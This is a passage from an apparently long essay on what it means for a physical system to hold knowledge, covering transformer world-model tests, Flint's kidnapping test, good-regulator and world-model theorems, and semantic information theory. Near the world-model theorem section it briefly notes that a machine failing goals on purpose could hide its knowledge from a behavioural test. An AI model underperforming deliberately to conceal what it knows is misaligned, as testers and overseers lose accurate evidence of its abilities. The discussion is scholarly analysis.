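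This condition is precise and testable, but very permissive. The counter is equally consistent if you read it as distinguishing nine heads in ten from one head in ten, and a count of one then means 90 per cent confidence instead of 75. Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's internal dynamics can't settle which interpretation is correct, though they leave open whether a designer's intentions or natural selection might. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to be uncertain about.

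The beliefs needn't be true. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the counter still qualifies as a consistent reasoner, even though it fails to notice the pattern. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) considers an observer that misses a similar pattern. The observer expects 0 and 1 with equal probability after every 1, and a certain 1 after every 0, but its environment alternates between 0 and 1. It never sees anything that its model rules out, but every 0 surprises it by one bit more than it would under a correct model.

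The condition is also too strict. For machines with finitely many states, it depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. If every state can follow every other under every input, only trivial interpretations remain. A computer would therefore have no beliefs about anything if stray heat could turn any memory state into any other, even once in a billion years. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which real machines would need.

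### A network that predicts orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts extremely well has learned the laws behind what it predicts. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

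Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately from their geometry, but it took Newton's laws to explain them and to solve other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton by examining how it generalised from a little data. They made 100 small data sets in which the correct output was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network organised orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy would tend to give similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

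They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of the network's predictions, the program produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple method with access to the true states made the predictions instead, the program found Newton's law all five times.

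The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. They came from one network, so they may show only that no short formula fitted its answers well. The task was also partly unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have learned that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two correct force values from each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do provide information about their masses. This again produced a wrong formula, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

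The same researchers trained networks, including a transformer, on the board game Othello. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the transformer on 100 examples. One score measured whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and a second measured whether it distinguished different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. A transformer that had never been trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84.

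Part of the explanation is that the trained network tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. An epsilon-machine for the whole game would distinguish boards that allow the same moves now but different moves later. A transformer can reread the entire list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry a summary of the board forward. In a simpler task, tracking a marker along a line with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an older type of network that does have to carry a summary forward scored 0.78 and 0.92. But the older type had no such advantage at Othello, so the transformer's ability to reread the moves can't fully explain its scores.

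The Othello network's original training had still given it a lot of usable information about the board, even if it didn't rely on the board when generalising from 100 arbitrary labels. When Vafa and colleagues retrained it to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for a network trained from scratch.

In a small further test, three language models from mid-2025 received the path of a planet and ten force values that were not labelled as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. Their training text contained plenty of physics, but that was not enough for them to recognise a case of a physical law in unlabelled numbers.

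### Knowing the pattern and knowing the cause

Even a perfect predictor need not know what causes what. The states of an epsilon-machine are called "causal states", but Shalizi and Crutchfield explain that they use causality only in its weakest sense, which is David Hume's. In this sense, one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. Shalizi and Crutchfield relax even this to allow for probabilities.

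A barometer regularly falls before a storm. As long as nobody tampers with the barometer, a machine that models the needle as the cause of storms can predict them as well as one that models both the needle's movement and the storm as effects of air pressure. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down, so successful predictions from untouched barometers cannot show which model is right.

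Successful prediction therefore shows knowledge of a pattern, within the range of cases where the predictions succeed. Kepler had a great deal of this kind of knowledge. Success is evidence of knowledge about causes only if the range includes cases where a predictor that had learned only the pattern would fail. The 10 million solar systems included no such cases. Every planet moved in an ellipse around a single sun, so a network could predict its position from the shape and timing of the orbit without representing gravity.

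## Influence on action

Action can expose errors that successful prediction leaves hidden. Someone who thinks a barometer causes storms can use it to predict them, but will fail to prevent one by holding the needle up. Flint's fourth candidate definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is that knowledge is whatever makes a system's goal-directed actions effective by fitting them to its environment. Flint had judged the earlier definitions against this informal idea, and tries to make it precise in this post.

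### Learning as commitment

Flint's first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite. It works out the satellite's position from noisy radio signals, and it has only enough power to transmit once. Suppose the satellite is equally likely to be in any of 16 positions, and a computer that starts listening now will eventually hit it nine times in ten, wherever it is. A graph of the computer's expected success against the satellite's true position is therefore flat. Just before transmitting, the computer has locked onto position 5. It will now succeed if the satellite is there and fail otherwise, so the graph has a single peak at position 5.

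The computer has become less flexible by learning, although people usually think that knowledge makes a person more flexible. Flint finds the same pattern in someone who grows up without technology and then learns to use a search engine. This person copes much better in the actual world, but worse in any possible world where search engines give false answers. There are far more ways for a search engine to be wrong than right. Flint suggests that gaining knowledge may mean gradually committing to the world being a particular way.

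### The kidnapping test

Flint turns this into a test with two go-karts. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering. If you freeze the world as this go-kart enters a right turn and swap in a left turn, it needs a few observations to detect the change. By then it has started to steer right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. The second go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. Swapping the turn doesn't affect how well it does.

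In general, you leave a system in environment A for a while, "kidnap" it, put it in environment B and compare its performance with that of a system that was in B from the start. You repeat this for many environments similar to A. As a formula,

knowledge of A = average over B of (performance in B from the start − performance in B after time in A).

For the computer that has locked onto position 5, the result is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for each of the other 15 positions. For a computer that hasn't started listening, the result is 0.

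The test rejects the data recorder. A third go-kart bumps along the walls like the second but saves all its sensor data to a hard drive. It has more mutual information with the course than the go-kart that plans, but the swap doesn't change how it drives, so it scores zero.

This scores the whole go-kart, but the tester wants to know about one region. The tester could instead swap the contents of that region between two go-karts, one approaching a right turn and the other a left turn. If each then steers for the other's turn, the region holds the information. This test resembles the interchange interventions that researchers perform on neural networks.

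A mistaken system can also score well. If the computer locks onto position 9 when the satellite is at 5, it will miss the satellite in 14 of the 15 other positions and score 0.83, almost as high as if it had been right. A go-kart that burst its tyres on broken glass in A would also do worse in every B. The obvious remedy is to require that the time in A also improved the system's performance in A, which excludes both cases.

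### A shoe and a thermostat

Two further cases, neither of them Flint's, count against the test even with this extra requirement. The first is a leather shoe, which moulds to its wearer's foot. After a month it fits that foot better than it did when new, and it fits a stranger's foot worse than if the stranger had worn it from the start. The shoe passes the test, though hardly anyone would say that it knows its owner's foot. Excluding the shoe because it has no goals and performs no actions would require a separate account of what an agent is, and Flint wanted a definition that doesn't take agents for granted.

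The second case is a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above it. Suppose it has been in a room at 16 °C, and its metal strip halves the difference between its own temperature and the air's every minute. If you move it to a room at 24 °C, the heating stays on for another minute, until the strip reaches 20 °C. A thermostat that had been in the warm room all along would have the heating off. The thermostat therefore passes the test, but only because its strip is slow. A thinner strip that halved the difference every ten seconds would cut the delay to ten seconds, and a thermostat that responded instantly would score zero.

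This is backwards, because the faster strip tracks the room more closely. The kidnapping test measures how long a system keeps acting on outdated information. That suits Flint's interest in knowledge that accumulates, but it misses anything a system knows just by sensing its current surroundings.

### The ship that charts a coast and sinks

Flint's own counterexample is the map on the sunken ship. Nobody ever acts on the map, so comparing performances cannot reveal the knowledge in it. A longer test would detect the knowledge of a robot vacuum cleaner that waits a year before using its model of its owner, but it would still miss the knowledge in the map.

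The simplest repair is to count knowledge that could be used, which would include the map because somebody might have rescued it. But somebody might also have analysed the recorder's hard drive or, with unlimited patience, the orbiting rock, so the repair needs a limit on what "could" covers.

The reader who made a parchment's knowledge relative to a navigator tried to supply the limit. In this proposal, a helmsman who has to reach a village by a certain time uses the map's knowledge of the coast if four conditions hold:

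- Changing the map would change the steering.
- Without the map, the ship would reach the village on time from fewer starting conditions.
- Seeing the coast as well as the map would add little.
- Seeing the coast would help a lot if there were no map.

The last two conditions check that the map helps by standing in for the coast and not in some other way. An unused map holds knowledge for the helmsman if a small change, such as moving it onto the ship, would lead to all the conditions being met. The case of the distant navigator who has no use for the map is not a serious problem, because a tester can give that navigator a task on this coast.

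Under the proposal, the sunken map holds knowledge, but the reader did not define a "small change". The result also depends on the agent. A forester who needs to know a tree's age can use its rings in this way, so the rings hold knowledge for the forester. The proposal is close to the definition based on decoders, with a goal added.

Another reader distinguished two senses of "containing knowledge". In the first, a region contains knowledge whether or not any agent can access it. In the second, the amount also depends on how easily a given agent can access it. Flint counts the sunken map as knowledge in the first sense, and ranks the go-kart's recorder low in the second. This distinction explains well why the two verdicts seem to conflict. But influence on action can define only the second sense, so the first still needs its own definition.

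The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, suggested modelling an agent as choosing an action for every possible state of the world, with a lack of information as a constraint on those choices. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way. Given a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind, the smith can treat them differently. A map likewise lets its holder steer differently along different coasts, even if they never set sail. The model therefore accounts for unused knowledge, but the recorder's hard drive removes the same constraint for anyone with enough time to analyse it. Without a limit on computation, the model can't rank the map above the recorder.

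### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

The kidnapping test credits a thermostat with a little knowledge for a bad reason, but some people think there are good reasons to do so. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a thermostat can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

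McCarthy claimed that thermostats have beliefs partly as a provocation, and admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand one. The thermostat still meets McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs, because its supposed beliefs arise from observation and lead to actions that serve its goal. McCarthy also preferred to ascribe only the beliefs needed to explain a thing's behaviour, which means none for a stone that doesn't change or do anything.

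Describing thermostats as having beliefs was useful in considering why the upstairs of McCarthy's house had overheated. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat might have wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. The same description also fits all thermostats, although they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

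McCarthy then asked about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way would help somebody repair it. The case resembles the sunken ship, since the thermostat's state still matches the room but no longer influences anything. If McCarthy is right, a state can count as knowledge because of the role it would play in a working system.

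John Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory is false if it denies this. He warned that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and nobody could explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. He openly asserted the starting point without arguing for it.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that all machinery has beliefs. He attributed beliefs only to systems that someone can best describe in terms of beliefs, which sometimes include thermostats. For example, it can be useful to tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats with the numbers 0 and 1. A number system should include 1, even though nobody would need the system just to count one thing.

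Most people believe Searle's starting point, but it doesn't provide the physical difference the tester is looking for. McCarthy's criterion does better, although "describe best" doesn't specify who is describing.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief. One treats having a belief as an objective fact about your insides, like being infected with a virus, and the other treats it as a matter of interpretation, more like having style. Dennett's own view has elements of both. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, we take this stance because it gives the right predictions and no other stance works as well.

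Explaining a thermostat's behaviour by what it wants and thinks barely improves prediction, because we can predict that behaviour just as well from a sentence about its metal strip. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so explaining them by what the animal wants and thinks adds something. A simple thermostat seems to fail the condition, because a single mechanism covers everything it does.

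Predictive gain explains why people become more willing to ascribe beliefs as machines become more versatile. But how much anyone gains depends on how well they can predict behavior without ascribing beliefs. A being that could track every atom in a human body would gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to people. As with the definition based on decoders, we have to specify whose abilities count.

### Why a state controls an action

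In 1988 Dretske proposed that a state represents something if it came to control an action because of what it indicates. For example, a thermostat's maker builds a metal strip into the furnace's switch because the strip's bending indicates the temperature.

Something that carries information can affect what happens without the effect depending on that information. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. Similarly, the hard drive in a go-kart's recorder adds weight and so affects how the kart corners, but the drive would weigh the same whatever was stored on it.

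Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, according to the abstract of *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In a thermostat, the cooling of the room triggers the furnace, and the structuring cause is whatever led the metal strip to control the switch. Dretske claims that what a state indicates can be a structuring cause.

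This gives better results than the kidnapping test. The thermostat passes no matter how fast its strip responds. The shoe fails because the pressure of the foot shaped the leather, and what that shape indicates played no part in that. Tree rings and the go-kart's recorder fail because they don't control anything.

The thermostat is an imperfect example, though, because its maker would have installed the strip even if they had wrongly believed that it bends with temperature. The explanation therefore depends on the maker's beliefs, which a physical definition is supposed to explain. Learning avoids this problem. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. The food strengthens the connection between seeing the light and pressing the lever because the lever really does provide food when the light is on. Dretske therefore identified beliefs with internal states that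 have gained control over behaviour through this kind of learning.

The drawback is that content depends on history. A thermostat whose parts came together by chance would represent nothing, even if it matched an ordinary thermostat atom for atom. A tester could not always tell the two apart by examining what is in the container now. The sunken map is also a borderline case. It never guided a ship, but the crew drew it because maps like it guide ships by showing where the coast is.

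### The good regulator theorem

Flint wanted a definition to imply that anything with goal-directed influence over the future accumulates knowledge. Several theorems come close to this by proving that, under certain conditions, a competent system must contain a model of its environment.

The earliest is in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator takes an action R, which combines with the state S of the rest of the system to produce an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing in the same state, so that

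R = h(S)

for some function h. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states translated by a fixed rule.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. If it always chose whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be more uneven and their entropy would be lower, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

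For example, suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator responds by heating the room, doing nothing or cooling it. If the room always ends up at the same temperature, the entropy of the outcome is zero, and the regulator's action is a function of the weather.

Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. In a deep cellar whose temperature never changes, a regulator that never does anything is optimal. Doing nothing is a constant function of the weather, so this regulator counts as a model of the weather. The measure of success is low entropy, so a heater that always keeps a room at 60 °C does as well as one that keeps it at 20 °C. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but they describe these as needlessly complex.

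Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect information about the system. Wentworth's repaired theorem assumes a regulator that makes the best possible decisions, receives information in two stages, and stores as little as it can from the first. The second-stage information determines which of many tasks the regulator faces. These tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities about the system lead to different best strategies on at least one task.

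Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the system's state. Storing two observations differently when they lead to the same probabilities would waste memory, and storing them the same way when they lead to different probabilities would make the regulator choose worse in some task. Suppose a robot has seen clues about which of 16 places in a container an object is in. If its only possible task is to guess which half of the container to search, it needs to store only one bit, but if it might have to bet on any place at any odds, it has to keep all 16 probabilities.

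This is a real model, but the theorem's conditions are strict. The memory condition excludes any system that keeps a log it doesn't need, so the theorem doesn't apply to most animals or computers.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop nearly all the conditions. They start with a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that the system never leaves once inside. You can then interpret each state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group. For example, if the heating is on only when the room is between 19 °C and 22 °C, you can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove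 that such beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and receives new inputs.

The theorem covers every good regulator, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with each new clue. They also stress that an observer has to choose what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which group of states to use. They suggest that defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists might reduce this freedom.

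### Agents that cope with changes

A more informative theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), requires an agent to succeed in many situations. The agent makes one decision, which affects its payoff but not its environment. Somebody changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent must then do nearly as well as possible without further training. This must hold for changes to any variable, including variables the agent cannot observe, and for random mixtures of changes. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

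Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's decisions are enough to recover the causal relations and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

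An agent's decisions can reveal its model. For example, a hypothetical agent decides whether to shelter from storms. Sheltering loses the agent 1 unit of utility and being caught in a storm loses it 4, so it should shelter if the probability of a storm is above 1/4. You tell the agent that you will cause a storm with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If p is the natural probability of a storm, the total probability is q + (1 − q)p. You raise q gradually and find that the agent starts to shelter at q = 1/6. Solving 1/6 + (5/6)p = 1/4 gives p = 0.1, so the agent behaves as if there is naturally a storm one day in ten.

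You can also tell the agent that you are about to push the barometer's needle down. If the agent then takes shelter, it treats the needle as a cause of storms. You could not have learned this from the predictions it makes when nobody touches the barometer.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To assess these patients well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But no real doctor could cope with every change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge. The theorem also doesn't cover driving a go-kart, because steering affects what happens next.

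### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents whose actions do affect the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. The agent can reach every state from every other, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, including goals it can achieve in either of two ways. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

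Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe what it does can then estimate every P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. You ask the agent to commit to one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls or that it opens more than k times. If a good agent changes its choice when k is about 30, the probability is about 0.3.

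For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11. Increasing n to 501 reduces this bound to 0.03. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

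They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for single-step goals need not have a model, because its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no reason to credit a thermostat, or a go-kart that bumps along the walls, with a model of its surroundings. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the original result to agents that can't observe everything, agents that act partly at random, and agents that are less general.

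The same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, and it uses only the agent's behaviour. It isn't trained on the right answers, which is a considerable advantage over the alignment maps that made untrained networks seem to implement an algorithm. The procedure also shows that the model it recovers is a model of the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that you can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, but this doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

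However, the theorem concerns the agent's policy, meaning the action it would take for every goal and history. It doesn't show that any part of the agent stores the probabilities or uses them to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table that listed a good action for every case. Richens and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

The implication also runs in only one direction, because an agent may have an excellent model and still plan badly. The procedure may then miss the model, as the kidnapping test misses the sunken map. It may also miss the model of a robot vacuum cleaner that fails on purpose. Because the procedure depends on the agent trying to achieve the goals it receives, it cannot guarantee that a tester would find knowledge that a machine is hiding.

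## Information a system needs to stay in existence

Tests based on action need a standard of success, such as a go-kart's lap time or a comfortable range of room temperatures. If an outsider chooses the standard, the result may reflect that person's goals and not the system's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead use the system's continued existence as the standard, which applies equally well to a rock and a bird. In 2018 they defined semantic information as the information a physical system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to continue existing. They were writing about meaning, but their definition also suggests that a region knows about its environment to the extent that it has semantic information about it.

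### Scrambling the correlations

To apply the definition, you divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a timescale and a starting distribution. The starting distribution gives the probability of each combination of system and environment states at the start. You then let the system and environment evolve over that timescale and measure the system's viability, meaning the degree to which it still exists at the end.

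Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy, −H(X), where X is the system's final state. A living thing has to keep its atoms in one of relatively few arrangements. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many arrangements that the system is unlikely to be in a living one.

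Next, you scramble the correlations by pairing the same systems with the same environments at random. If p(x,y) was the probability of finding system state x with environment state y, it becomes p(x) × p(y). The laws by which everything develops stay the same. Then

value of information = viability without scrambling − viability with scrambling.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent's memory records which. The agent has time to visit only one side, and it dies if it finds nothing. For simplicity, the entropy here covers only the agent's body, which has one living state and 1,024 equally likely dead states. With its memory intact, the agent always survives, so the entropy is 0 bits. If the memory is scrambled, the agent dies half the time, and the entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. The value of the information is the difference, 6 bits.

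The value doesn't show which correlations the agent needs. In another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, the agent has 1 bit of information about its surroundings that it needs to survive and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. Complete scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits, so they also consider partial scrambling, which treats some states of the environment as interchangeable. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that can remain without changing the viability. In this example it is 1 bit, so the semantic efficiency, which is this amount divided by the total mutual information, is about 0.1 per cent.

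They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows exactly where the food is. It can eat food that is at most one place away. The mutual information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat immediately if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, so it needs to know only whether the food is in place 1, in place 5 or in the middle three, which takes 1.37 bits. The efficiency is about 0.6.

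This method also identifies what the information is about, which the number of bits doesn't. The semantic content of a system's state is the set of probabilities it gives for the environment after you scramble everything the system doesn't need. If the agent's memory records "place 2", the semantic content is that the food is equally likely to be in place 2, 3 or 4.

The information discussed so far, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call stored semantic information, is in the system from the start. A bacterium, however, keeps acquiring information as it senses the chemicals around it. For such cases, they scramble the environment's influence on the system at every step instead, and they call the result observed semantic information.

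### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

In one of the three cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe, you swap rocks between fields and wait a year. The rocks are no more likely to have crumbled than if you had left them alone, so the information they had about their fields has very little value. This measure handles rocks much better than mutual information does, which counts the orbiting rock's many imprints even though they do nothing to hold it together.

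A hurricane is a harder case because it needs a constant supply of energy, which it gets from heat flowing from warm ocean to cold air. But a hurricane moved to another place with a warm ocean and cool air would be in much the same condition an hour later, so it doesn't need information about the particular water beneath it.

Some birds store food and remember where they put it. If you move them to other forests, they can't find the food they stored, and more of them die within a year. The new forests may contain just as much stored food, but the birds' memories no longer match its locations. The value of their information is therefore high.

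The definition is also asymmetric, unlike resemblance and mutual information. A bacterium may need information about the nutrients around it, but the nutrient solution doesn't need information about the bacterium.

### Accurate information that does harm

The value of information can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. They also simulated an agent that moves away from the food in the row of five places, and that would live longer if it had less information. This agent and the one that seeks food both have 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits for the first and +22.1 bits for the second.

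The amount of semantic information therefore doesn't show whether a system uses its information well. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) make a similar point about information in general in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. In their example, a controller faces a random yes-or-no challenge and must give the matching response. Its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, its internal link 5 per cent and its actuator 10 per cent. A second controller is identical except that it reverses its action. Each link carries the same amount of information in both, yet the first succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent. A controller that acts at random succeeds half the time, so if survival depended on this task, scrambling would harm the first controller and help the second.

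LuValle and colleagues also prove that the task requires some information. If a controller fails with probability ε < 1/2, each link must carry at least 1 − H(ε) bits, where H(ε) is the entropy of an event with that probability. A success rate of 78.8 per cent requires at least 0.25 bits per link. The proof assumes that the challenge is unpredictable, that it can affect the response only through these links, and that no single response works every time. An animal with a thick enough shell might not meet the last condition, because it can survive an attack without detecting it.

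They suggest testing real organisms by disrupting a channel and measuring survival, but have not done this. They warn that the disruption must not simply injure the organism. Scrambling has a related problem, because it may add energy to the system or remove it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert ignore any such change, and admit that this may not always be justified.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard negative value as a way for information to misrepresent the world. This is doubtful, because the agent that avoids food has a perfectly accurate record of where the food is. Similarly, someone who witnesses a murder may be killed for knowing who did it, even though what they know is true.

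### Why they leave out evolutionary history

Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast their definition with theories that base meaning on natural selection. A frog snaps at small black spots because this behaviour fed its ancestors. Under such a theory, the frog's response is about flies because of that history.

They have two reasons for not using this approach. It covers only things that have undergone natural selection, so it is unclear how to apply it to non-living systems, designed organisms or the earliest cells. It also makes meaning depend on a system's past, but they want meaning to depend only on how the system behaves in a given environment.

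This approach suits the shipping container because it works even if the tester doesn't know how the contents got there. A frog that formed by chance this morning would have as much semantic information about flies as an ordinary frog in the same pond. But a frog whose keeper feeds it by hand would have none, even if its eyes and brain worked as before.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) tested the definition on a simulated forager. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, heads for food within range of its sensor and collects any food within a smaller distance. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. The researchers scrambled the information by adding random errors to the sensor's reading of the food's direction, and ran 10,000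 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Moderate noise hardly affected the forager's lifetime, but beyond a threshold the lifetime fell sharply. The explanation is geometric. Suppose the sensor's range R is twice the collecting distance r. If the forager heads for food at the edge of its range and is up to 30 degrees off course, it still passes close enough to collect it. Knowing the direction to within 30 degrees either way narrows a full circle to a sixth of one, which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In general, the threshold is

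log₂(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits.

The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. The same threshold appeared with four ways of searching for food, including a random walk.

This example illustrates surplus information. A perfect sensor needs infinitely many bits to specify a direction exactly, and the forager can manage almost as well with two or three. But any error makes the forager travel slightly further to collect its food, so its lifetime varies slightly with noise even below the threshold. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, information is surplus only if viability stays the same without it, so on a strict reading every bit is semantic. To get a finite amount of semantic information, you have to decide how large a loss of viability to ignore.

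The forager's semantic information also depends on its environment. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that a forager with a completely random sensor can live almost indefinitely if food is plentiful enough. In that environment, a forager with a good sensor would have no semantic information about the food, even though it turned towards every item correctly.

### Other models and other goals

*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applied the same ideas to a model planet on which black daisies absorb sunlight and white ones reflect it, which keeps the temperature within the range that daisies can tolerate. The researchers treated the daisies as the agent and measured viability by the share of habitable land they covered. The correlations between the daisies and their environment grew stronger as the star became brighter. The researchers left out the scrambling because it would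 have taken too much computation, so their results don't show whether the daisies need those correlations.

*Information-theoretic description of a feedback-control Kuramoto model* (Sowinski, Frank and Ghoshal, 2024) sets out practical steps for applying the theory to dynamical systems and tries them on linked oscillators. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thresholds in this model depend on how the oscillators are connected. The paper also proposes laboratory tests with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules, and argues that using semantic information is among the most distinctive features of life. It suggests that hurricanes may maintain themselves without using semantic information.

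Some applications replace survival with another goal. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* (Stano, 2023) describes a model of a synthetic cell that produces a toxin when it detects a signal from cancer cells. The cell and its environment had 2.32 bits of mutual information, of which 1.92 were semantic. "Viability" in this model meant success in producing the toxin, which was the designer's goal, regardless of whether the cell survived. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) extends the definition of semantic information to cover information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence".

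The procedure therefore works for any goal that someone can measure. This makes it more useful to engineers, but it again relies on the outside observer Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

### Causal Leverage Density

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, removes the goal altogether. The Buddha's teachings changed the world, but probably did little for the Buddha's own survival, and the family line seems to have ended with a son. Bartlett therefore measures how much difference information makes to the future, whatever the difference is. You scramble some information in a system, let the system run for a chosen time, and compare the probabilities of its final states with what they would have been otherwise:

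causal leverage density = D(p, p′) / number of bits scrambled,

where p and p′ are the two sets of probabilities and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 bit if they have no states in common.

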